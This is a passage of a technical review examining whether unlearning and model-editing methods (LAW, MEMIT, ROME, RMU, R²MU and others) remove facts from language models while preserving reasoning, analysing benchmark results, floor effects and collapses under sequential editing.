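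An ARC Easy question might be "Which gas do plants take from the air to make food?" The answer is a fact that could be written as the triple (photosynthesis, uses, carbon dioxide). According to Wang and colleagues, the easy subset includes questions that standard algorithms had already answered correctly. A stable score on ARC Easy is therefore mainly evidence that washing was selective and spared facts that were not on the list.

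After LAW washed the Wikipedia facts from GPT-2 XL, the model's score fell by 4.6 percentage points on LAMBADA, 2.2 on HellaSwag and 1.3 on ARC Easy. If washing removed knowledge and spared reasoning, LAMBADA should have fallen less than ARC Easy. GPT-J lost 2.6, 1.7 and 2.7 points on the same tests. Its ARC Easy figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same score, 59.51%, after both the Wikipedia and CounterFact washes.

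The LAMBADA results also include perplexity, which is more sensitive than accuracy because it reflects how much probability the model gave to the right word, not only whether that word was its top choice. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely words. The Wikipedia wash raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 10.6 to 13.3, a 25% increase, while its accuracy fell by 9% of its original value. GPT-J's perplexity rose by 16% and its accuracy fell by 4%. The washed models gave less probability to many words that they still predicted correctly.

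In all three tests, the model only has to supply a word or choose among a few endings. It never has to write out a chain of steps in which an early mistake spoils the rest, so the tests don't measure how small losses compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair a mistake, it will complete a 20-step argument 82% of the time. If washing lowers accuracy on each step to 97%, the score on a one-step test falls by two points, but success on the 20-step argument falls to 54%.

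### GSM8K and the floor effect

GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, does fit the definition. Wang and colleagues ran it after each wash but left it out of their averages because its scores are on a different scale. Under a lenient scoring rule that extracts the answer from whatever the model writes, GPT-J solved 4.25% of the problems before washing and 3.79% after LAW washed the Wikipedia facts, while GPT-2 XL went from 2.05% to 2.12%. Under a rule that is stricter about format, GPT-J went from 3.49% to 3.26% and GPT-2 XL from 1.21% to 0.99%.

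Small changes like these look reassuring, but a score this close to zero has almost no room to fall. This is a floor effect. The paper gives standard errors of 0.56 points for GPT-J before washing and 0.51 after. They imply a test of roughly 1,300 problems, of which GPT-J solved about 55 before the wash and 49 after it. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

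√(0.56² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.76 points

and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.0. GPT-J could have lost almost half of what little arithmetic it had, and this result would still be compatible with that. For GPT-2 XL, the same calculation allows a loss of about half its original score. A comparison problem by problem would narrow these intervals, since the washed and unwashed models attempted the same problems, but the paper reports only totals.

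A model can also answer some school problems correctly by luck, without any valid working, because many have small whole numbers as answers. It would still get those right even if it had lost all ability to do arithmetic.

GPT-J's score fell slightly after each of the three LAW washes, under both scoring rules, which could be a sign of a small real loss. But all these comparisons use the same unwashed GPT-J as their baseline, and if its score was slightly high by chance, every washed model would look slightly worse.

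A stronger model would have scored above the floor. Wang and colleagues left out Llama 2 because MEMIT worked poorly on it, and they considered fixing this unrelated to their own method. That reason is not entirely convincing, because LAW needs a good MEMIT edit to start from. They say LAW can be applied to any transformer with MLP layers, but they have shown this only for two models that can barely do arithmetic.

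### Erased, or only harder to reach?

Even an excellent reasoning test would give little evidence about whether facts and reasoning are separable if the washed facts were still in the weights. An edit can break the route from a prompt to a fact without removing the fact, which researchers call suppression, as opposed to erasure. The model then fails the recall test, but any reasoning that depends on the weights holding the fact can work as before. If LAW only suppresses facts, we should therefore expect reasoning to survive whether or not it is separable from them.

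The extreme case is a system that appears to forget facts without any change to its weights. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) does this for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A small classifier checks this chain sentence by sentence. When a sentence reveals something the model is supposed to have forgotten, REDaCT cuts the text off there and inserts a vector, learned in advance, that steers the model towards saying it does not know as it continues. In tests with questions about fictional authors, none of the final answers leaked a forgotten fact, and a score for the model's other knowledge stayed within 0.016 of its original value of 0.787. Judged by answers alone, this would count as a nearly perfect deletion with almost no side effects, even though every fact is still in the weights.

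LAW does alter the output matrix W, but there are reasons to suspect that part of its effect is suppression. Wang and colleagues write that LAW disrupts the model's confidence in the target knowledge. LAW also takes its keys from the last token of the prompt, whereas causal tracing placed the recall of a fact at the last token of the subject's name. The changes LAW adds to the MEMIT edit may therefore interfere with how the model processes the question and leave some of the stored association intact. This would fit the CounterFact results, in which both washed models could still answer some reworded questions, but the washing experiments do not test this conjecture.

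Other unlearning methods often leave knowledge behind. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using both direct questions about forgotten facts and indirect questions that depend on those facts. For example, a model that has forgotten which country Louis Joseph was a citizen of should also be unable to name the continent that country is in. Forgetting on direct questions did not reliably predict forgetting on indirect ones. One method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 59% on direct questions, but by only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Models also recovered some forgotten facts under procedures that gave them no new information about those facts, more often on indirect questions than on direct ones.

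These figures probably overstate how much knowledge remains. A model that no longer knows the country can still guess "Europe", because there are far fewer continents than countries, and the scores are not corrected for guessing. In some cases accuracy on indirect questions rose after unlearning, which residual knowledge cannot explain. Qian and colleagues did not test MEMIT or LAW either. Their results make it a serious possibility that LAW suppresses facts rather than erasing them, but do not establish that it does.

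### Competition mathematics after unlearning

Before unlearning, reasoning models score well above the floor on difficult tests. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), a different group from LAW's inventors, tried to remove hazardous knowledge from two such models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They measured its removal with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields about 25%.

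Their main baseline was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). For texts to be forgotten, RMU trains the model to replace its hidden state at a chosen layer with random content. Let M(x) be the hidden state for a text x, M₀(x) its value in the original model, u a random vector and c a constant. RMU minimises

‖M(x) − cu‖² on texts to forget, and ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² on texts to retain.

The other baseline, NPO (negative preference optimisation), trains the model to treat the forget texts as responses to avoid.

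The table also includes R²MU, which Wang, Fan and colleagues propose. It adds two terms to RMU's objective. The first applies the random target to chains of thought about the forgotten material, because RMU alone left relevant information in about a fifth of the 8B model's chains even when it had removed the final answers. The second keeps hidden states unchanged on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and "R²MU without protection" omits it.

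| Model and method | WMDP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without protection | 32.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 30.9% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 75.7% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
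| 14B, R²MU without protection | 31.0% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU | 30.7% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

AIME 2024 and MATH-500 consist of competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, so, like ARC Easy, it tests knowledge as well as reasoning. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

RMU lowered the 14B model's scores by 20 points on AIME, 21 on MATH-500 and 9.5 on GPQA. With the same target, it did much less damage to the 8B model, whose MATH-500 score did not fall and whose AIME score fell by 7 points, about two of the test's 30 problems. NPO reduced the 14B model's scores to zero on all three tests.

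GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so a model that had lost all its reasoning would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. A score of zero means that the model gave no usable answers at all, so it had lost the ability to produce coherent text that ends in an answer. This doesn't show that it needed the hazardous knowledge in order to reason.

The MMLU scores are the most relevant to the washing study. Without the protective term, R²MU left the 8B model unable to solve a single problem on the three reasoning tests, yet the model's MMLU score was within a point of its score under full R²MU. MMLU needs only short answers, and its scores did not reflect the complete collapse of long reasoning. LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC Easy need equally short answers, so a washed model might keep its scores on them and still lose the ability to reason at length. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had too little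 of that ability for anyone to notice its loss.

In the same rows, the model lost its reasoning but kept most of its factual recall. This is weak evidence for the missing half of a double dissociation, because this version of R²MU deliberately scrambles the model's chains of thought. It could stop the model from writing out a chain of thought without affecting whatever the model uses to draw inferences.

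### Can an unlearning method protect reasoning?

Full R²MU brought the MMLU and WMDP scores down about as far as RMU did while keeping MATH-500 within 3 points of the original on both models. The weights can therefore be set so that the models fail on hazardous questions but still do competition mathematics. The LAW results support the same kind of existence argument, but the reasoning tests here are much better.

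It also has similar weaknesses. RMU and R²MU push hidden states towards random vectors, which is likely to block access to knowledge but may erase very little of it. The protective term trains on mathematics solutions, and two of the three reasoning tests are in mathematics. The 8B model's MATH-500 score rose from 40.0% at a quarter of this term's usual weight to 84.2% at the full weight. Reasoning survived because the training preserved it, and we do not know how well the models kept kinds of reasoning that the training did not cover.

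Maccoby and Wang tested R²MU on a different task and got much worse results. They first taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about fictional authors, then removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, with the largest set corresponding to 400 questions. On the 8B model, R²MU's chains of thought about the removed authors collapsed into repetition or nonsense for at least 95% of the answers that did not leak the facts. R²MU's objective is to scramble chains of thought on precisely this material, so the collapse is consistent with the good mathematics scores. The damage to the model's other knowledge is more worrying, as its score there fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585.

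Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also report that R²MU severely damages reasoning, here in models that process images as well as text. Every weight-changing method they tested lowered the share of chains of thought that a second language model judged sound. They conclude that parameter updates inevitably disturb reasoning, but they tested only a handful of methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, which is too little evidence for such a general claim.

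Their own method, R-MUSE, leaves the weights alone and steers the model by changing its hidden states as it runs. It first finds the directions in which hidden states differ between step-by-step solutions and direct answers, and treats these as reasoning directions. It then finds a direction that leads from recalling a fact to refusing to answer, and removes any part of it that lies along the reasoning directions. This applies the direction version of separability to hidden states. With this safeguard, one model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep was 54.0%, against 54.1% originally. Without it, accuracy dropped to 34.0%. The refusal and reasoning directions may well overlap, but the comparison cannot establish this, because the version without the safeguard also lacked the gate that decides which questions to steer. Steering questions unrelated to the forgotten facts could account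 for much of the loss.

Some claims of preserved reasoning are hard to interpret because of their baselines. *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to remove biased knowledge by updating only the parameters identified as most involved in the bias. The paper reports a 62.6% improvement in reasoning performance over existing methods. But if those methods badly damaged the models, a large improvement could still leave reasoning far below its original level.

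Tests on Big-Bench Hard, a mixture of tasks that includes multi-step arithmetic and Boolean expressions, suggest a trade-off between forgetting facts and keeping reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qian and colleagues found that RMU kept 99.2% of the original score but reduced accuracy on direct questions about the target facts by only 22%. Another method, PALU, kept only 49.9% of the Big-Bench Hard score. It is unclear how much PALU made the model forget, because the paper reports 93.0% overall, but its detailed results for the same model range from 81% down to −26%, depending on the type of question.

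### How close these studies come to mass deletion

None of these studies repeats LAW's experiment on a stronger model. RMU, NPO and R²MU change weights by gradient descent, as do the retraining methods that did badly in the washing study, so their damage may come from that style of training and not from the loss of knowledge. REDaCT and R-MUSE delete nothing. The forget sets are also smaller or narrower than LAW's, which targeted more than 40,000 separate facts in GPT-J. WMDP covers a few hazardous subjects, and the largest set of fictional authors corresponds to 400 questions. A small or narrow set may occupy directions that reasoning rarely uses, but this is much less likely for tens of thousands of unrelated facts.

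*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) has the target closest in form to LAW's. It defines a concept as all the triples that contain a given person or event, and its experiments use models including Mistral-7B. The model generates the triples itself, so nobody has to supply a list of facts. For "Harry Potter" it might produce (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). Training then lowers the probability of "defeated Voldemort" after the name. The model generates new triples as training proceeds, which can catch facts missed in the first round. A second training objective lowers the probability of whole explanatory passages about the target. The method addresses one weakness of LAW, which works from a fixed list and may miss related facts. But it too relies on gradient descent, and it removes what the model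 knows about a chosen target rather than a mass of unrelated facts. Yamashita and colleagues report that unrelated knowledge and general utility survive, a broader and less demanding claim than that multi-step reasoning survives.

Their definition suggests a better test of separability, which the washing study does not include. Under that definition, a model must not produce a forgotten triple unless the prompt already contains it, so a model that has forgotten where James Gobbo lived may still use the information when someone supplies it. One could wash thousands of facts from a model, put some of them in the prompt, and set problems that require combining them in several steps. The unwashed model would get the same prompts for comparison. If the washed model did equally well, its reasoning over those facts would have survived the loss of its ability to recall them. If it did worse, the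 edit would have damaged more than recall, since the prompt supplied the missing facts.

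## Benchmark losses after mass editing

LAW removed about 21,700 facts from GPT-2 XL, which lowered its benchmark average by 2.7 points. In 2024, four groups reported much heavier losses after far fewer edits, sometimes only one. Their edits replace an answer instead of deleting it, and most are sequential.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, covered the widest range of tasks. They edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 with facts from zsRE. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used KN, which modifies the individual MLP neurons that respond to a fact, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change. They tested the edited models on maths word problems (GSM8K), natural language inference, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, named entity recognition and sentiment classification.

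Gu and colleagues applied KN and ROME one fact at a time, and scores fluctuated but tended downwards as the edits accumulated. A single KN edit brought LLaMA-1's scores close to zero on every task. They also used MEND and MEMIT to edit many facts in one update, which is the design closest to LAW's. In most cases, performance fell as the batch grew. They plot these scores but don't tabulate them, so a precise comparison with LAW's losses isn't possible.

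Two of their tests measure less than their names suggest. The prompt for "open-domain" question answering includes a passage to consult, so it doesn't test recall. The GSM8K prompt has a slot labelled as a hint just before the request for the final number. If that slot holds a worked solution, the model only has to read off the result. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later study by several of the same researchers, reports GSM8K scores as high as 90.8% for an edited LLaMA-2 7B. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 14.4% for the same model before any edits. A gap this large suggests that the prompts in the later study contained solutions, and those in the researchers' earlier study may have too.

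### Gradual decline, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta and colleagues measured how GPT-J's performance declined as they made ROME edits one at a time. About every ten edits, they tested the model on four yes-or-no language tasks with 200 examples each: sentiment, paraphrase, inference and grammatical acceptability. Scores fell slowly at first. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts, a single edit left the model unable to do any of the tasks, recall its earlier edits or accept new ones. Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit, and it had the same effect when they applied it first.

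MEMIT did less harm. After about 1,400 edits, GPT-J abruptly began to forget earlier ones, but it kept its scores on the four tasks. The inserted facts were more fragile than the ability to classify sentences, although tasks with two possible answers are not very sensitive to damage. GPT-2 XL did worse than GPT-J under MEMIT and lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its abrupt decline.

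Li and colleagues (not the group behind R-MUSE) provide the most detailed scores. They applied CounterFact edits sequentially to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models. All the edits in the table used MEMIT. BBH is Big-Bench Hard, and CommonsenseQA is a five-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 40.0% | 59.2% |
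| | 50 | 45.7% | 15.1% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| | 100 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 62.3% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| | 50 | 62.1% | 39.7% | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| | 100 | 24.6% | 1.7% | 7.7% | 31.8% |
| | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 0 | 45.2% | 20.3% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| | 100 | 44.9% | 18.5% | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0 | 53.5% | 34.5% | 46.7% | 66.0% |
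| | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first 50 edits with MEMIT barely changed the scores of the base models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but by 500 edits both scored zero. On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, a zero means that the model gave no usable answers. Li and colleagues also made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET. The models then responded to every input with an empty string or random characters, which they call the muting effect.

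A collapsed model can appear to improve. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, although its scores on all four benchmarks in the table were then zero. Several collapsed models scored either 56.67% or 43.33% on ToxiGen. These two figures add up to 100%, so each model was probably giving every text the same label.

GPT-2 XL, one of the two models in the washing study, scored at or near the floor on MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA before any editing, so its stable scores after 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits are little evidence that it withstood them. MMLU stayed at 21.0%, GSM8K went from 1.4% to 1.5%, and CommonsenseQA went from 19.4% to 19.9%. Its BBH score, also low to begin with, halved from 3.8% to 1.9%.

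The same floor effect weakens the claim by Li and colleagues that larger models are more resistant. The Pythia models they tested, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all scored close to chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA before editing. The scores reported for MEMIT on the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are identical, which looks like a copying error. After 10 edits with ROME, the 1-billion-parameter model still scored 25.5% on MMLU, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.6%. Ma and colleagues report that larger models are less resistant. After 300 edits with MEMIT, GPT-2 XL's scores were largely unchanged, while those of LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B were close to zero.

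Li and colleagues also conclude that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly. But their figures for Llama-2-7B Chat under ROME are nearly identical to those for the base model. After one edit, both score 15.31% on GSM8K, although the unedited chat model scored 20.3%. Perhaps someone evaluated the base model twice. Under MEMIT, the chat model held up better than the base model, but Mistral-7B Instruct scored zero after 100 edits, when the base Mistral still answered some questions correctly.

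These collapses came from sequential edits, so they don't contradict the much milder losses from washing. Of the four groups, only Gu and colleagues measured how a single large batch of edits affects general benchmark scores.

### One model, three outcomes

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit can ruin a model. They applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and counted a collapse whenever perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000. Out of more than 20,000 edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama-2-7B. The worst of these edits reduced GPT-J's accuracy from 61.4% to zero on LAMBADA and from 75.4% to 51.9% on PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical tasks.

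Editing any one of 107 facts caused at least one model to collapse. Yang and colleagues then edited these facts into each model in sequence, and did the same with 107 ordinary facts for comparison. The first set caused a collapse in fewer than 60 edits for nearly every combination of model and method. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. A model may keep its benchmark score because the edits failed, so the score means little without the edit success rate.

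Three of the studies edited a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model about 100 times with the same methods, and their results differ widely.

| Study and facts | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: 100 from CounterFact | All benchmarks at or near zero | MMLU down 1.6 points, GSM8K down 4.5 | No clear loss, even after 1,000 edits |
| Yang and colleagues: 107 from CounterFact, hard facts excluded | No benchmark down more than 1.5 points | Six benchmarks down 8 to 19 points | Close to guessing or zero on all six |
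| Ma and colleagues: about 100 from zsRE | Decline becomes noticeable | Close to zero | Already badly degraded after 20 edits |

For ROME, the choice of facts may explain much of the disagreement. A random sample can include a hard fact, and Yang and colleagues had excluded all the ones they knew of. The MEND results are harder to reconcile. Gupta and colleagues also found that MEND cannot reliably make a series of edits, and that GPT-J forgot the earlier ones almost at once. Li and colleagues' edits may not have accumulated in the weights, but the researchers focused on general abilities and did not report how many edits took effect.

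The number of edits is a poor predictor of how much damage a model will suffer. Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods are safe for a few dozen edits, but in one study 107 ordinary ROME edits did almost no damage, while a single ROME edit destroyed a model.

### Does editing harm every ability equally?

Li and colleagues found that editing affects a model's different abilities roughly equally, which is their most important finding for the separability hypothesis. If this is right, edits aimed at facts would harm a model's reasoning as much as its knowledge.

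Their benchmark labels make this hard to judge. They class BBH as world knowledge, though many of its tasks require reasoning and hardly any facts. They class TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, as reading comprehension, and their tables give no scores for it. They class CommonsenseQA as reasoning, but it also tests facts that can't be deduced, such as where people usually keep a broom. The clearest available contrast is between MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, and GSM8K, which mainly tests reasoning.

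The next table shows the share of each score that the model lost. For MMLU and CommonsenseQA, it counts only the part above chance (25% and 20%, respectively). BBH mixes answer formats, so its figures are not corrected for guessing and understate the loss. The table omits models whose scores all fell to zero, because a model that cannot produce an answer appears to lose every ability equally.

| Model and edits | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | BBH |
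|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 100 MEMIT edits | 8% | 14% | 32% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B, 100 MEMIT edits | 100% | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B, 50 ROME edits | 90% | 99% | 71% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, 50 ROME edits | 63% | 56% | 58% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, 50 ROME edits | 43% | 43% | 27% | 17% |

Mistral-7B's losses after 50 ROME edits were roughly equal, at least on the three tests other than BBH. After 100 MEMIT edits, however, Llama-2-7B lost four times as large a share of its GSM8K score as of its MMLU score. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the 4.5-point drop has a standard error of about 1.3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. Under ROME, the same model lost a larger share of its MMLU score than of its GSM8K score, so editing does not consistently harm either knowledge or reasoning more.

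A comparison at nearly equal MMLU scores also suggests that the damage varies in kind as well as in degree. Llama-2-7B scored 44.2% on MMLU after 20 ROME edits and 44.3% after 100 MEMIT edits, but its GSM8K scores were 14.9% and 9.9%. If a single quantity such as general soundness determined performance on both tests, the GSM8K scores should also have been about equal. However, the evidence comes from single runs, and each MMLU score is uncertain by nearly half a point.

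The extra loss on GSM8K might come from small errors that compound over a long solution rather than from special damage to reasoning. If the model became 5% less likely to get each of eight steps right, its score would fall by about a third.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for a program's total downloads over three months, given 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama-2-7B correctly answered 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, the model still calculated 180 for the second month and 126 for the third, but it left the first month out of the sum and answered 306. After 100 edits, it again calculated 126 for the third month but gave that as the answer. In both cases the text was readable and the arithmetic was right, but the answer was not the three-month total the question asked for. This is one randomly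 chosen problem, and the overall GSM8K score had not yet fallen at 50 edits, so it shows only one way a solution can fail.

Yang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against equal harm because they cover six tests. The scores below are for Llama-2-7B after 107 ordinary MEMIT edits. The loss is again corrected for guessing where the test allows it.

| Test | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
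| Natural Questions | 18.6% | 1.2% | 94% |
| MMLU, four subjects | 36.9% | 28.3% | 72% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 20.4% | 6.9% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 57.1% | 47.5% | 30% |
| LAMBADA | 68.1% | 49.2% | 28% |
| PIQA | 78.5% | 70.7% | 27% |

Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into a search engine. Its standard version in the software that Yang and colleagues used is closed-book, meaning the model gets no passage to consult. Scores fell most on the two tests that depend most on stored facts, as separability would predict, but the model also lost two-thirds of its score on SQuAD 2.0, which supplies a passage containing the answer when there is one. Both SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions require the model to write out a particular answer, so damage to that ability could have lowered both scores.

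Whatever the cause, the table casts doubt on how the washing study measured reasoning. LAMBADA and HellaSwag, two of its three benchmarks, are among the tests least affected by editing. A model can keep about 70% of its score on them after losing almost all its ability to answer Natural Questions and two-thirds of its ability to answer from a passage. The edits targeted only 107 facts, which can't account for most of the wrong answers on Natural Questions, so MEMIT must have disrupted recall well beyond those facts.

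### What equal losses would mean

Even if editing lowered every score by the same share, this would not show that knowledge and reasoning use the same weights. They could occupy entirely separate directions in an MLP layer and still both depend on operations such as parsing the prompt. Let K꜀ be the keys that those operations use. If an edit makes ΔK꜀ large, every score will fall, even if Δ has no effect on any fact or reasoning key.

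A large error in one MLP layer's output can also disrupt later layers that the edit did not change. We should therefore expect general damage to the network to cause uniform losses across benchmarks, whether or not facts and reasoning are separable.

Unequal losses across benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because editing could damage some abilities more than others, or some tests could be more sensitive to the same disturbance. Comparing the edits with random weight changes of equal size would help to separate these explanations, but the four studies compare editing methods only with one another.

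The collapses count against the component version of the hypothesis, which assigns reasoning to attention. ROME and MEMIT alter only MLP output matrices, and both brought GSM8K scores to zero or close to it, so reasoning does not survive arbitrary damage to MLP layers. This doesn't prove that MLP layers carry out the reasoning, since the attention layers above them may have been receiving corrupted input.

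These results count much less against the direction version, because a failed edit shows only that a particular method did not find a change to W that spares reasoning. ROME and MEMIT, unlike LAW, do not explicitly limit how much a series of edits combined disturbs the model's processing of ordinary text.

### Newer models and broader tests

The models in the four studies are old and weak by current standards, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3 8B, which collapsed under sequential MEMIT edits too. They found that changing the definitions of concepts damaged models sooner than changing facts about named subjects. After 50 definition edits with ROME, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another was 0.7%. Guessing would yield about 50%, so the model had almost stopped giving valid answers.

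The more recent *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a wider range of abilities. It evaluates Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under continual editing on mathematics, scientific reasoning, instruction-following and declining questions the model cannot answer. It also checks whether the model can use an edited fact as an intermediate step in a chain of reasoning. These tests are more relevant to separability than HellaSwag or PIQA, and the model is good enough at arithmetic for a loss to be visible.

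*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports almost no change in MMLU scores after editing. Its method trains a model on stories built around the new facts and on questions that take several steps to answer. Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.1% before editing and between 85.0% and 85.2% after training on each of three data sets. Short-answer MMLU can miss a collapse in a model's ability to write long answers, but such a collapse would probably have lowered these scores because the model had to reason step by step before answering.

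This result shows that a large modern model can learn new facts without a measurable drop in its MMLU score. However, the method uses further training rather than a closed-form update to MLP matrices, and it adds knowledge instead of erasing it. MMLU is also a weak test of mathematics. To find out whether the collapses of 2024 still occur, researchers would need to make thousands of MEMIT-style edits to a current model, both in one batch and in sequence, and test it on problems as hard as those in MATH-500.

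## Why the same number of edits can spare or ruin a model

In the washing study, Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to attach the end-of-text token to the 40,182 Wikipedia facts that GPT-J knew, all in a single batch, and the model's benchmark average fell only from 65.60% to 64.36%. When Li and colleagues made 500 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B in sequence, its scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell to zero. Both groups used the same formula to write new associations into MLP matrices, so the difference between deleting facts and editing them cannot by itself explain the conflicting results.

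### Which differences researchers have tested

The washing and editing experiments also differ in their schedule, the weight λ on the old keys, the model and the benchmarks. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports the most useful tests of these differences, because they change one thing at a time on the same model.

| Difference | Closest isolated test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch or sequence | Liu, Liu and Li: 2,000 sequential edits, with and without protection for earlier edits | Survival with protection, collapse without it |
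| Weight λ | Liu, Liu and Li: λ of 15,000 or 30,000 in sequential MEMIT | Weights change less, but editing performance suffers |
| Source of the key | Liu, Liu and Li: last token of the subject or of the prompt | Much more damage with the prompt's last token |
| Insertion or deletion | None on the same model and facts | Unknown |
| Model | Ma and colleagues: 300 sequential MEMIT edits to three models | GPT-2 XL largely unchanged, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 near zero |
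| Benchmark | Yang and colleagues: six tests of one edited model | Losses of 27% to 94% of the original score |

Whether the edits are made all at once or one at a time seems to matter most. After Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit all 20,877 facts in the same collection into GPT-J one at a time. Afterward, the new answer had the higher probability in 49.5% of cases, no better than chance. This sequence was about twice as long as the batch, but the damage came early. On Llama-3-8B, scores on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks, fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits, and GPT-J showed a similar trend.

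When edits are made one after another, MEMIT's standard formula omits the keys of earlier edits. Liu, Liu and Li included them by adding kkᵀ for each earlier edit. After 2,000 sequential edits, LLaMA-3-8B scored 59.8% on MMLU with this change and 10.0% without it, while Qwen3-4B scored 62.4% with it and 10.0% without it. These scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the four answer letters. A model that gives the same letter for every question scores about 10%, so without the change, the models' answers probably no longer depended on the questions.

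The extra keys do more than limit how much each edit changes the weights. As a control, Liu, Liu and Li replaced them with the same number of keys from randomly chosen facts. This limited the growth of the weights somewhat, but editing performance fell notably.

The value of λ does not explain the contrast with washing. Wang and colleagues set λ to 100,000 for the batch of 40,182 Wikipedia facts, or about 2.5 per fact. A sequential editor with λ at 15,000 gives the old associations that whole weight against a single new fact, yet the model can still collapse. Sequential editing penalizes each update separately and does not limit their sum, whereas a batch edit penalizes the combined change. Suppose each update changes the model's outputs on ordinary text by a small amount ε, measured as a squared length. If T updates push outputs in unrelated directions, the total change is Tε, but if they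 all push the same way, it is T²ε. With ε = 0.00001 and 500 edits, the total is 0.005 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

LAW takes its keys from the last token of the prompt. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so these keys overlap. In the sequential tests on LLaMA-3-8B, keys from the prompt's last token left MMLU at 49.5% after 300 edits, compared with 60.1% for keys from the subject's last token, even with earlier edits protected. The model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. LAW makes its edits in one batch, which should avoid the accumulation seen in sequential editing, but overlapping keys may be one reason it lowered benchmark scores more than MEMIT did.

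### A worked example with two directions

A small example shows why the cost of an edit depends on its key. Let each key have two entries and let the MLP matrix return a single number. Suppose that ordinary text gives

KKᵀ = diag(100, 1)

so ordinary text uses the first direction a hundred times as heavily as the second. An update Δ = (a, b) disturbs ordinary text by ‖ΔK‖² = 100a² + b². Dividing by ‖K‖² = 101 gives the relative disturbance, the quantity that LAW limits with β.

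Now require the output for one fact to change by exactly 1.

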